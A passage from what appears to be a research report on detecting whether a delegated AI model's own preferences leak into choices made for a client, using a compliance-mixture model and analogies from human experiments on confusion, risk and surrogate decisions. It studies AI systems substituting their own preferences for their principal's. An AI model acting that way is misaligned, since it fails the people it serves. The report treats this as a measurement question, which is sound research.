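The delegation design relies on the same assumption. Suppose a model should give the client 80 dollars' worth of the first good, but gives 77 when the goods are called A and B and 75 when they are called milk and juice. The experimenter could attribute three of the five missing dollars to ordinary error and the other two to the model's own preference for a 60/40 split between milk and juice. This is correct only if the model calculates equally well in both cases. If familiar names make it less accurate, so that it moves a sixth of the way toward an even split instead of a tenth, it would also give 75 even if its own preference had no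 effect.

The mirror-image client, who should get $20 of milk, reveals this particular change, because extra drift gives that client $25 and the pull of the model's own split gives $27. But the model would also give the two clients $75 and $27 if it had a drift of a fifth and added a dollar for milk because milk is a staple. Ruling this out requires more clients or goods, and some confidence that the model makes the same kinds of mistake with all of them.

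The agents in the simulation pursued the goals that the network was given, but in delegation the experimenter knows only the client's goal, not whether the model pursues it. If she estimates the model's usual errors from choices between goods about which it has strong preferences, she will count the effect of those preferences as error and fail to detect it. The calibration tasks therefore need options between which the model is indifferent.

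A researcher's account of a model's errors will never be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which inaccuracies the standard accounts of planning can tolerate. Some are harmless, but slightly misjudging how much an agent discounts the future, or how its actions change its surroundings, can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. This result doesn't apply directly to a single budget split, which involves no discounting, but it is a reason not to assume that a nearly correct account of a model's errors yields a nearly correct account of its preferences.

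### A mixture of two choosers

A model whose answers average 78 might answer 78 every time, or it might answer 80 nine times out of ten and 60 the tenth. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) builds a theory of delegation on the second possibility, but for choices from menus instead of divisions of a budget.

The theory starts from the Luce rule, a standard description of random choice. Each option has a positive utility, and the chance of choosing it is its utility divided by the total utility of everything on the menu. In the Luce Alignment Model, the human principal has utilities u and the AI has utilities v of its own. When the AI chooses for the principal from a menu S, the probability that it picks x is

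ρ_AI(x, S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S)

where u(S) and v(S) are the totals for the menu. With probability α the AI chooses as the principal would, and otherwise it chooses for itself. Suleymanov calls α compliance. Alignment is a separate matter, namely how similar u and v are. An AI with awful preferences can be highly compliant, and an AI that ignores its principal can serve her perfectly if it happens to want the same things. In the running example, 1 − α corresponds to the leak coefficient: answering 80 nine times out of ten and 60 the tenth means an α of 0.9 and a leak of 0.1.

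α is measurable because of a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the odds of choosing x over y stay the same whatever else is on the menu. A single Luce rule always satisfies it, because the odds are u(x)/u(y), but a mixture of two Luce rules generally doesn't. Suleymanov proves that the AI's choices satisfy independence only if α is 0 or 1, or if v is proportional to u.

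Suleymanov's three-option example shows how this works. The probabilities in each cell follow the order of the options on the menu.

| Menu | Principal's choices | AI's choices for the principal |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| x, y | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| x, z | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| y, z | 2/3, 1/3 | 8/15, 7/15 |

The principal chooses x over y at odds of 3:2 on every menu that has both, and the odds for the other pairs don't vary by menu either. Setting u(x) = 1 gives u(y) = 2/3 and u(z) = 1/3. The AI looks indifferent on the full menu, but its odds of choosing x over y are 1:1 when z is available and 7:8 when it isn't.

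To find α, take two menus, S and T, that both contain x and y. Write a for the AI's probabilities and h for the principal's, and calculate

Δ = a(x,S)·a(y,T) − a(y,S)·a(x,T)

Φ = a(x,S)·h(y,T) − a(y,S)·h(x,T) + h(x,S)·a(y,T) − h(y,S)·a(x,T)

α = Δ/Φ

Δ measures how much the AI's odds change between the menus. Φ applies the same measure to the AI's odds on one menu and the principal's on the other, in both directions. Substituting the mixture into these expressions eliminates every term that involves only u or only v, because each Luce rule satisfies independence by itself. This leaves Δ = α(1 − α)C and Φ = (1 − α)C, where C depends on how u and v differ, so α = Δ/Φ.

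With the full menu as S and the menu of x and y as T, Δ is 1/45 and Φ is 2/45, so α is 1/2. Subtracting the principal's half of the mixture from the AI's choices and rescaling gives the probabilities with which the AI would choose by itself. On the full menu, its chance of picking x would be (1/3 − 1/2 · 1/2)/(1/2), or 1/6. For y and z the results are 1/3 and 1/2. The AI's own utilities are therefore v = (1, 2, 3), which rank the options in the opposite order to the principal's, even though the AI picks all three equally often from the full menu.

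The theory can also be refuted, because if it is correct, every pair of menus on which the AI's odds change must give the same α. This is the central condition of five, and Suleymanov proves that the choices fit the model if and only if all five hold.

The formula fails when the AI chooses just as the principal would. Both Δ and Φ are then zero, and the data fit an AI that always complies, whatever its preferences, as well as an AI that shares the principal's preferences, however much it complies. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two. The difference matters because a small drop in compliance would do no harm if the AI shared the principal's preferences, but could do a lot of harm if it had opposite ones.

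In what Suleymanov calls the field setting, the analyst sees only the AI's choices. If there are at least four options and the choices violate independence, the data still determine both sets of utilities, except for some coincidental values, but not which set is the AI's and which is the principal's. In a second example, u is (1, 2, 4, 5), v is (1, 4/5, 2/5, 1/5) and α is 3/4. Swapping u with v and changing α to 1/4 gives exactly the same choices. The analyst learns that there are two opposed sets of preferences and that one of them governs three-quarters of the choices, but can't tell whether that one is the AI's or the principal's. An induced utility removes this ambiguity, because the experimenter wrote the principal's preferences herself.

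### Incompetence inside the mixture

The Luce Alignment Model has no separate category for mistakes. It assumes the AI always acts either for the principal or for itself, so the method has to classify an incompetent AI as doing one or the other. The next two cases, which show how it does so, are deductions from Suleymanov's equations, not results stated in the paper.

Suppose an AI has no leak. Four times out of five it follows the principal's Luce rule, and otherwise it loses track and picks uniformly at random from the menu. Uniform random choice is itself a Luce rule with equal utilities, so the AI's choices fit the model exactly, and the formula returns α = 0.8 and v = (1, 1, 1). In Suleymanov's terms, this AI is indifferent among the options and acts on its indifference a fifth of the time. We can't tell from its choices whether it is doing that or lapsing.

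A flat v is at least a warning sign. But lapses may not be uniform. If the AI takes the first option whenever it loses track, and every menu lists x before y and y before z, the formula yields an extremely strong taste for x, and then for y. Shuffling the menus makes these lapses uniform on average.

The method misjudges a different kind of incompetence more badly. Suppose the AI always follows the principal's preferences, but with the wrong amount of randomness, so that its probabilities are proportional to u² instead of u. On the full menu it picks x, y and z with probabilities 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14. Its odds of x over y are 9 to 4 on every menu, so it satisfies independence. Its choices also differ from the principal's, which rules out both full compliance and full alignment. That leaves only α = 0, so the method classifies the AI as fully autonomous, with preferences v = (1, 4/9, 1/9),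 even though it picks the principal's favorite more often than the principal does. An AI that was slightly too random would also be classified as fully autonomous.

This is a practical problem for an experimenter who invents her principals. A written formula determines which option is best, but not how often the client would choose the second best. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) separates the two by making choice probabilities proportional to exp(s·U). Here U is an option's expected utility, and s is the chooser's sensitivity to it, the inverse of a temperature. (Helzner writes sensitivity as α, which in this report means compliance.) Choice probabilities depend only on the product of s and the differences in U, so one can estimate s only after fixing the scale of U. Squaring u, as in the example above, is the same as doubling s.

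The experimenter should therefore estimate s, the AI's sensitivity to the client's formula, instead of assuming it. Suleymanov's result for field data suggests that, with four or more options, she can recover two sets of utilities from the AI's choices alone and check whether one matches the client's formula at some value of s. If one does, she can attribute it to the client and treat the other as possible leakage. If the AI's choices satisfy independence, there is only one set to recover. When that set matches the formula at some s, the natural interpretation is that the AI is following the formula, but with the wrong amount of randomness.

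Comparing the AI's choices for clients with opposite goals helps here too, because an AI's own preferences should be the same whoever the client is. An AI that is merely too decisive would seem to have the utilities (1, 4/9, 1/9) when it serves the client in the example, and (1/9, 4/9, 1) when it serves a client with the opposite goals. Because this v reverses with the client, it can't be a fixed preference of the AI's.

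Real data may leave a quantity very uncertain even when ideal data would identify it. In Helzner's simulations, adding choices with known probabilities made the chooser's utilities identifiable in principle. But at realistic sample sizes, adding these choices reduced uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1% compared with adding the same number of ordinary choices.

### Other reasons for changing odds

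The Luce Alignment Model attributes every failure of independence to a second set of utilities. But independence was the weakest of the six axioms of rational choice that Buchanan and Foster checked in language models, and the shifts they saw after adding a plainly worse option may have nothing to do with a second set of utilities. To check, a researcher can add an option so bad that neither the client nor the AI would ever pick it. Such an option has almost no utility for either of them in the mixture, so it should leave the odds of x over y unchanged. If the odds change anyway, the cause is something other than a second set of preferences, and the formula for α isn't reliable for that AI.

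An AI can also misunderstand what is on the menu. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, give the example of a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization. The AI defines economics more broadly than the user does and recommends an article from a political science journal. In their theory, the AI has a single ranking of the options and always picks the highest-ranked option in its own version of the menu. They assume that if one menu contains every option in another, the AI's version of the first also contains every option in its version of the second.

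That assumption is enough for some inferences. If the AI picks y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that includes the small one, it must rank x above y, because it had y in mind both times and passed it over the second time. Without a reversal like this, part of the ranking can remain undetermined. In one of their examples with three options, the choices show only that x ranks above y, and z could rank anywhere. So every recommendation might suit a client even if the AI's ranking differs from hers.

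The ambiguity disappears under the stronger assumption that the AI's versions of two menus are nested only when the menus themselves are. The AI's choices then fully determine both its ranking and its misreadings. Menus with one option then reveal the misreadings directly, since an AI that answers y when x is the only option has taken x for y. An experimenter can easily include a few such menus, but they would not help with an AI that understands the menu and misreads the client.

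### What unprompted choices add

Suleymanov treats the AI's autonomous choices as unobservable because the AI always acts for some principal. An experimenter can approximate these choices by offering the same menus with no client and no goal, which gives a direct check on the recovered v. If v = (1, 2, 3) describes the AI's own preferences, then in this test it should pick x, y and z from the full menu with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and it should choose y over x at odds of 2 to 1 when z is not on the menu.

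An AI with either kind of incompetence would usually fail this check. The AI that lapses at random appears to have a v of (1, 1, 1), so if it shows clear favorites when choosing unprompted, indifference can't explain its lapses when working for the client. The AI with the wrong amount of randomness appears to have a v of (1, 4/9, 1/9), and its unprompted choices would match that only if it happened to share the client's ranking.

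When the AI chooses exactly as the principal would, its unprompted choices can also show whether it is complying or aligned. If they differ from the choices it makes for the principal, it must have set its own preferences aside, so α is 1. If they are the same, it is aligned, and its compliance remains unknown until it chooses for someone with different preferences.

An experimenter who also observes the AI's unprompted choices no longer needs to assume independence to estimate α. On any single menu, α is the distance from the AI's unprompted probability to its delegated one, divided by the distance from its unprompted probability to the principal's. For option x on the full menu in Suleymanov's example, this is (1/3 − 1/6)/(1/2 − 1/6), or 1/2, which agrees with the earlier answer. If the AI with the wrong amount of randomness also had unprompted preferences of (1, 2, 3), the same calculation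 would give a compliance of about 1.43. Compliance cannot exceed 1, so the experimenter would know that the mixture was the wrong description.

Random lapses are harder to catch this way. Suppose the AI that lapses a fifth of the time also has unprompted preferences of (1, 2, 3). When it chooses uniformly from the full menu, each option's probability is exactly halfway between the client's and the AI's own. Half of the lapses therefore look like leakage, and the calculation gives a compliance of 0.9, even though the AI never acted on its own preferences. The two-option menus give 0.925, 0.9 and 0.875. Only the small differences between these figures would show that something was wrong, and detecting them would take very many choices.

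A more practical check is to include a client who wants exactly what the AI wants. A leak can't affect this client's results, because the AI's preferences favor the same choices, so any shortfall must come from mistakes. The experimenter can measure that shortfall and subtract it from the shortfall for other clients. This again assumes that the AI makes the same mistakes for everyone. If it took less care with clients whose goals differed from its own preferences, the subtraction would be too small, and some of its mistakes would be counted as a leak.

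Even if v matches the unprompted choices, it may not be the AI's own preference. The mixture includes only one set of utilities besides the client's, and that set could just as well reflect the typical-user prior.

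## Human experiments in which personal taste should not matter

When a person's preferences give her no reason to answer a question incorrectly, any wrong answer is a mistake. Economists have used this idea to study generosity and attitudes to risk. They start with a choice that people seem to make out of preference, remove the reason for that preference, and see how much of the behavior remains. The participants don't choose for a client, but the economists had to separate preferences from mistakes, as the delegation design must.

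### Kindness or confusion

In a public-goods game, each member of a group divides some tokens between a private account and a shared one. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) used groups of five. A token in the private account earned its owner one cent, while a token in the shared account earned every member half a cent. Giving a token cost the giver half a cent and earned the other four players two cents in total. Someone who wants only money should give nothing, but people in such games usually begin by giving about half of what they have. They may give out of kindness or because they misunderstood the game. Because nobody can give less than nothing, a player who wants only money but makes a mistake will also appear generous.

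Andreoni removed most of the reason for kindness by paying people according to rank. In each round, the player with the highest token earnings in a group received 95 cents and the player with the lowest received 65. Giving nothing was still the best strategy, but the group now shared a fixed sum, so giving could not make it richer, and anyone who still gave was probably confused. In a third condition, players saw their rank but kept their ordinary earnings, which let Andreoni separate the effect of rank pay from the effect of knowing one's rank.

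Over ten rounds, with 40 people in each condition, players gave 44% of their tokens in the ordinary game, 23% when they also saw their rank, and 13% when rank determined their pay. Andreoni also counted how often people gave anything. He attributed 33% of these decisions in the ordinary game to confusion and 43% to kindness. The remaining quarter or so could have been either, because that much giving disappeared when people saw their rank. Confusion therefore accounted for between 33% and 57% of cooperation. The share he attributed to confusion fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last.

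Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, replaced the other members of each player's group with three computers. Players knew this, and they saw what the computers would contribute before deciding how much to give. They gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in groups of people. If players were equally confused in both conditions, confusion accounts for 28.6/52.8, or 54%, of the giving in groups of people.

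Giving to the computer groups fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, while giving to human groups fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole decline in ordinary giving. Subtracting giving to computer groups from giving to human groups implies that kindness grew from 16% of tokens to 37%. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, deliberately kept people confused by withholding information they needed to understand the game. What they still learned explained 41% of the change in giving over time, which Bayer and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

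Andreoni's method probably overstates confusion. Rank pay makes the game more complicated, and it makes any remaining selflessness look like a mistake. One of his players gave everything in the later rounds to "give others a chance". Computer partners may have the opposite effect, since the incentives are easier to see when no other person is involved. Both methods put confusion at around half, but they agree less closely than this suggests, because Andreoni counted decisions and Houser and Kurzban counted tokens. In tokens, Andreoni's rank players gave only 28% as much as his ordinary players.

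Later work raised the estimate. Many people give more when the rest of their group gives more, and economists often take this as a preference for fairness. To measure it, they ask each player how much she would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) also used computer partners in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, and found the same types of player as in games between people. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of the players based their giving on what the computers gave. People who misunderstood the game also tended to cooperate more. Burton-Chellew said in a University of Oxford release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), that many of them seemed to think generosity would earn them money.

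In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 people play with both humans and computers. On average, people gave humans 6.8 units out of 20 and gave computers 6.0, or 89% as much. By Houser and Kurzban's reasoning, confusion would account for 89% of giving. Only 7% of participants matched their giving to that of humans and gave computers nothing, while 65% gave more when the other players gave more, whether those players were humans or computers.

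### Did people know they were playing with computers?

The calculation assumes that people knew whether their partners were humans or computers. *Conditional cooperation: Kindness or confusion* (2016), an economist's critique, calls the reasoning circular. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West assumed that people could misunderstand a game that resembles everyday life, yet understand a much stranger line in the instructions about computers. If people had overlooked that line, they would have behaved just as they did. This explanation is less plausible for the 2022 experiment, in which everyone faced both kinds of partner and some faced them side by side. But Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept that people might be so used to cooperating that they do it even with a computer.

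Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argue that social norms may be the main reason people give to computers. They made people pass a quiz before playing and reported that at most 4% then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of the people in one of these experiments still gave the wrong answer to the question used in 2016. That question asks whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute, and the correct answer is no. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues never ran the game with a shorter quiz, so they can't say that the longer one cleared up the confusion.

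Another way to test for confusion is to remove it and see whether people give less. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling some players which strategies earn the most for themselves and for the group had no statistically significant effect on giving. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give because they don't know the best strategy, though the players may have read the explanation as carelessly as the rest of the instructions.

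People distinguish between humans and machines when the decision is simple. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, about 30% of participants shared with another person, but only 9% shared with a machine when nobody received its earnings. A computer partner therefore seems to remove most of the motive for generosity, which makes confusion a likelier reason for much of the giving to computers in the harder game. However, the 89% estimate is probably too high for public-goods games in general, because asking people to respond to each level of giving may itself suggest that they should.

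### Lotteries without the risk

When choosing between lotteries, people tend to value a small chance of winning at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less. With losses they do the reverse, so they will pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely one. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. People also seem to give losses more weight than equally large gains, a tendency called loss aversion. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains both by how people weigh probabilities and losses.

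Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the familiar patterns in how people value lotteries persist when there is no risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, which gave a 90% chance of $25. Its "mirror" paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is exactly $22.50. A person who dislikes risk has good reason to value the lottery at less than $22.50, but anyone who likes money is making a mistake if they value the mirror at any other amount.

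Oprea had each person value twelve lotteries and their twelve mirrors in randomly ordered blocks. To value a set of boxes, people went down a list of rising sums of money and marked where they began to prefer the money to the boxes. Among the 184 people in the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

Loss aversion was about 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. If half the boxes hold a loss of $10 and the other half a gain of $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain, so everyone should prefer it to nothing. Yet on average, people accepted such a mirror only when the gain was considerably more than $10.

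People who departed further from average payoff in mirrors also tended to do so in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.62 when measuring only how far each person leaned toward the classic patterns. By Oprea's classification, 59% of people showed the patterns in mirrors at least as strongly as in lotteries. Only 14% showed them in lotteries alone, as the standard theory predicts. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing a set of boxes, and that much apparent risk preference is a response to complexity.

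In another version, people stated a value directly instead of working down a list. This change in method shifted their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, which suggests that a single kind of question may not reliably reveal a preference.

### The dispute over mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalyzed the data and attributed the original result to a confusing design. Before the valuations, participants answered questions about how lotteries and mirrors pay, and three-quarters made at least one error. Among those who made no errors, the median person valued mirrors at exactly what they pay but still showed the fourfold pattern in lotteries.

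Many people also gave incoherent answers. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants valued at least one plainly better set below a worse one, such as a 90% chance of $25 below a 10% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the figure was still 12.4%.

Simonsohn offers two explanations for why people gave similar answers for mirrors and lotteries. Some people probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have stopped paying attention and answered near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a set worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50. With losses, the same inattention produces the other half of the fourfold pattern.

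Carelessness could also produce the correlation between lotteries and mirrors. Suppose that nobody has any attitude to risk, but one person answers $12.50 on four questions out of ten and another on one out of ten. On average, the careless person overvalues a set worth $2.50 by $4, and the more careful one by $1. Each makes the same average error for lotteries as for mirrors, so the correlation across people would be perfect.

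Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the reanalysis depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the *mean* valuations of mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. About three-quarters of the deviations were in the direction of the classic patterns, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong as in the full sample. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. Excluding everyone who made even one error would therefore exclude many people who understood the rules by the time they gave their valuations.

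He seems to be right about the median. A model that answers 80 nine times out of ten and 60 once has a median error of zero, although it takes an average of two dollars from the client's first good. But the direction of the deviations doesn't rule out carelessness. Someone who picked a value at random between $0 and $25 would err toward the fourfold pattern more than 80% of the time, because most of the scale lies on that side of the right answer.

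Oprea and Simonsohn agree that measurement errors can look like the preferences under study, and that experimenters have paid too little attention to this. They disagree partly over words, since Oprea might count giving up and choosing the middle as a response to complexity. The substantive question is whether people were as confused in the older experiments that support prospect theory. The rate of incoherent answers suggests they were much less confused than Oprea's participants. His data are therefore better evidence that mistakes *can* look like risk preferences than that mistakes explain most of what researchers have found.

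A simple choice between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25 would avoid part of the problem, because careless answers would push the result toward an even split rather than toward an apparent liking for long shots. Data Colada describes such an experiment by George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they faced lotteries, but not mirrors. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider (2023) in which people made almost the same simple choices with mirrors as with lotteries, so the evidence from simple choices is also divided.

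### Noise that looks like dislike of risk

Several studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) showed how a lopsided menu of choices could create this link even if ability and attitudes to risk were unrelated.

Suppose a menu lists ten choices between a safer and a riskier option, and the riskier option gets better down the list. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should take the safer option in the first four rows and the riskier one in the other six. If she carelessly flips a coin on four randomly chosen rows, she will average 4.4 safe choices and look slightly averse to risk. On a different menu, where she should take the safer option six times, the same carelessness gives an average of 5.6 safe choices and makes her look slightly fond of risk. If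 people with lower ability make more random choices, they will seem more averse to risk on the first menu and less averse on the second.

In a large sample of the Danish population, Andersson and colleagues could make the correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion negative or positive by changing the menu. They concluded that ability was related to how randomly people chose, not to how they felt about risk. A researcher who used only one of the menus would have found a stable, statistically significant relationship and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

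### Two ways to read the correlation

A person's errors on mirrors could predict her choices between lotteries for two reasons. She may have a real attitude to risk and apply it to the mirrors as well, perhaps because she has mistaken them for lotteries. Her preference would then affect her performance on a task with a known answer. Or she may find every set of boxes hard to value, so that the same difficulty causes both her errors and her apparent attitude to risk. Banki and colleagues believe the first happened to some of the participants, and Oprea believes the second happened to most, but both would expect a high correlation.

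The leak coefficient is ambiguous in the same way, because a habit that affects both a model's delegated and unprompted choices can make the coefficient positive without any leak. The people in Aberdeen whose mistakes with tokens were associated with higher bids for lasagne are probably a human example of this.

Oprea compared people, whereas an experimenter studying one model would usually compare items. This does not remove the problem of differences in carelessness, because some items are harder for the model to think about than others. The harder items can have the same effect as careless people, producing both larger errors in the delegated task and more distorted unprompted choices.

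To tell the two readings apart, the experimenter can borrow the idea of reversing the menu. Suppose she suspects that the model drifts toward the middle of whatever list of answers it sees. She can offer the possible amounts for the first good as a list from 20 to 100 in half the trials and from 0 to 80 in the others. The middle is 60 in one list and 40 in the other, and both contain the best choices for clients who should get 80 and 20. If the pull is a tenth of the distance in either case, the predictions are:

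| What affects the answers | Unprompted choice, list 20–100 | Unprompted choice, list 0–80 | Mean error for the two clients, list 20–100 | Mean error for the two clients, list 0–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference for 60 that leaks | 60 | 60 | +1 | +1 |
| A habit of drifting to the middle of the list | 60 | 40 | +1 | −1 |

If the experimenter offers only the longer amounts, from 20 to 100, the two explanations give the same results. If the experimenter uses both lists, the habit appears in the unprompted choices and in the errors, and averaging over the lists cancels it. Averaging also cancels the noise at the ends of the lists, where answers can miss in only one direction.

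This works for an error whose direction the experimenter can reverse. For an error she can't identify, it is better to make the unprompted choice easier and leave the delegated task as it was. Oprea mentions doing the same with lotteries, by removing the complexity and seeing whether the patterns disappear, but he thought this harder to carry out because it is difficult to check that a lottery has really become simple. With a language model, the experimenter could replace the unprompted budget split with choices between one unit of each good. If preferences inferred from these easy choices still predict the errors in the hard delegated task, a shared difficulty is a less likely explanation. If only the unprompted budget splits predict them, the supposed preference may be a product of the budget format.

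The experimenter also needs to check whether the model understands that it is choosing for someone else. A model that overlooks the client and chooses for itself resembles a person who mistakes a mirror for a lottery. Its answers would reflect a real preference, but the remedy would be a clearer instruction. In a copy of each conversation, she can ask the model whose goal it was supposed to serve and what that goal was. She should decide before seeing the data how to treat wrong answers to this question, and report the results with and without those trials, since Oprea and his critics drew different conclusions from the same participants' data partly because they disagreed about whom to exclude.

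## Human experiments on choosing for other people

When a patient is too ill to make decisions, doctors may ask a surrogate, often a relative whom the patient chose in advance, to decide as the patient would have. The surrogate has her own wishes about the same treatments. Marks and Arkes (2008) describe the concern that surrogates mistakenly replace the patient's preferences with their own, which psychologists call projection. Researchers can check a surrogate's answers by asking patients who can still speak for themselves.

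### What surrogates get wrong

*Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports two studies, one with 60 college students who acted as surrogates for a parent and one with 361 elderly outpatients and the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates predicted whether the other person would want life-sustaining treatment in a series of hypothetical illnesses, and said what they would want for themselves. The researchers therefore had the right answer, the surrogate's prediction and the surrogate's own preference for every case.

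The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to those of the person they were predicting for. Most of their wrong predictions matched what they would have wanted themselves. Yet surrogates who predicted that the other person would share their wishes were right more often than those who predicted a difference.

What we can learn from a surrogate's errors depends on how often she and the patient agree. With a yes-or-no question, a wrong prediction is always the opposite of the patient's wish, so it matches the surrogate's own wish only when the two disagree. Suppose they agree on 70 decisions out of 100, and the surrogate gets 30 wrong. If her mistakes fell at random, about nine of the 30 would match her own wishes. If most of the 30 match, her mistakes are biased toward what she wants.

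A surrogate who always answered with her own wish would also be right 70 times out of 100, without using anything she knew about the patient. Real surrogates do about as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time.

The surrogates in these studies were not given an induced utility, that is, a formula for the patient's wishes. They had to guess, and a guess that leans toward their own wishes may be the best one available.

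### A sample of one

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, reported that people see their own responses as relatively common. In one study, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many other students would agree than students who refused did. The two groups' estimates couldn't both be right, and many psychologists took the difference as evidence of irrationality.

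The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that it need not be. Let p be the share of students who would wear the board, and suppose that a student considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her best estimate is then 1/2. Now she finds that she would agree to wear it. If she is a typical draw from the student body, this had a probability of p, so she should now weight each value in proportion to p. Her new probability density is 2p, and the expected share is the integral of p · 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. By the same reasoning, a student who would refuse should expect only 1/3 to agree.

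Two reasonable students could therefore differ by 33 percentage points in their estimates. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives the general rule that after seeing k people out of n agree, one should expect a share of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to agree. Dawes (1999) explains the logic without the formula. Any given person is more likely to make a common choice, and because correlation is symmetric, one person's choice is also evidence of what is common. He observes that psychologists call this inference a false consensus effect only when people draw it from their own choice.

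This result depends heavily on the uniform prior, because someone's own choice should count for less when she knows more about other people. For example, a student who has already seen 18 others split evenly should expect 52% (11/21) to agree if she would agree herself, and 48% (10/21) if she wouldn't.

Projection can also make predictions more accurate, as Hoch (1987) pointed out in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*. It helps when a person's own position is a good guide to other people's, which it usually is, because most people are in the majority more often than not. Krueger and Clement give an example with four actors, two liked by 70% of filmgoers and two by 30%. If tastes for the four are unrelated, a filmgoer's own likes and dislikes will correlate positively with the actors' popularity 65% of the time and negatively 8%.

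How far a surrogate should project her own wishes onto a patient depends on how closely surrogates' and patients' wishes correlate. Suppose that their wishes, measured on a numerical scale, have the same average and spread and correlate at 0.4. A surrogate who knows nothing else about the patient should guess a point four-tenths of the way from the average wish to her own. Her mean squared error would then be 16% lower than if she guessed the average for everyone. If she went eight-tenths of the way, her error would be the same as if she guessed the average, and if she gave her own wish, it would be 20% higher.

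### Projection beyond what the evidence allows

To find out whether people project too much, Krueger and Clement had 122 students say whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry". The students then estimated what percentage of adults would agree with each. The researchers took the true percentages from the test's manual and correlated each student's errors with the student's own answers. The average correlation was 0.16, meaning that students tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they accepted, relative to those they rejected.

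This comparison is similar to comparing a model's delegation errors with its unprompted choices. Shrinkage to the centre can't explain the result here, because it would have made the correlation negative. Students were somewhat more likely to agree with popular statements, and estimates too close to the middle are too low for those statements.

Krueger and Clement warned some of the students about the bias, showed others the true percentage after each estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this reduced the bias. The students' estimates correlated with the true percentages at only 0.07, but they would have been even worse without projection, since the correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. The students failed to adjust for how typical they were. Those whose answers were a good guide to the population projected no more than those whose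 answers were a poor guide.

In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich board and estimated how many people had agreed to wear it. Students who said they would wear it themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than the others, a smaller gap than Dawes's argument justifies. Next they imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20. Krueger and Clement calculated that after 20 participants, the students' own choices should make a difference of only 4.55 points, but the gap was still 14.89 points.

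Part of this gap arises because people are generally reluctant to learn from samples. After hearing that all 20 participants had agreed, the willing students estimated 67% and the unwilling ones 52%, when the rule gives more than 90%. Other students, who imagined drawing 20 blue chips in a row from an urn, were also too cautious, estimating on average that 84% of the chips were blue. Better evidence that people treat their own choice as special comes from an experiment in which each student learned how one randomly chosen person had answered a question. The two answers were one observation each and should have counted equally, but the student's own answer shifted the final estimate by 21 points and the other person's by fewer than 10.

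Krueger and Clement also raise the possibility that the influence runs the other way, with people adopting choices they believe are popular. Of the students who heard about the 20 participants before deciding for themselves, 43% said they would wear the board, compared with 31% of those who decided first. The difference was not statistically significant, which Krueger and Clement took as tentative evidence against this possibility. That evidence seems weak, because the 12-point difference was in the direction this possibility predicts.

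### Estimating both pulls together

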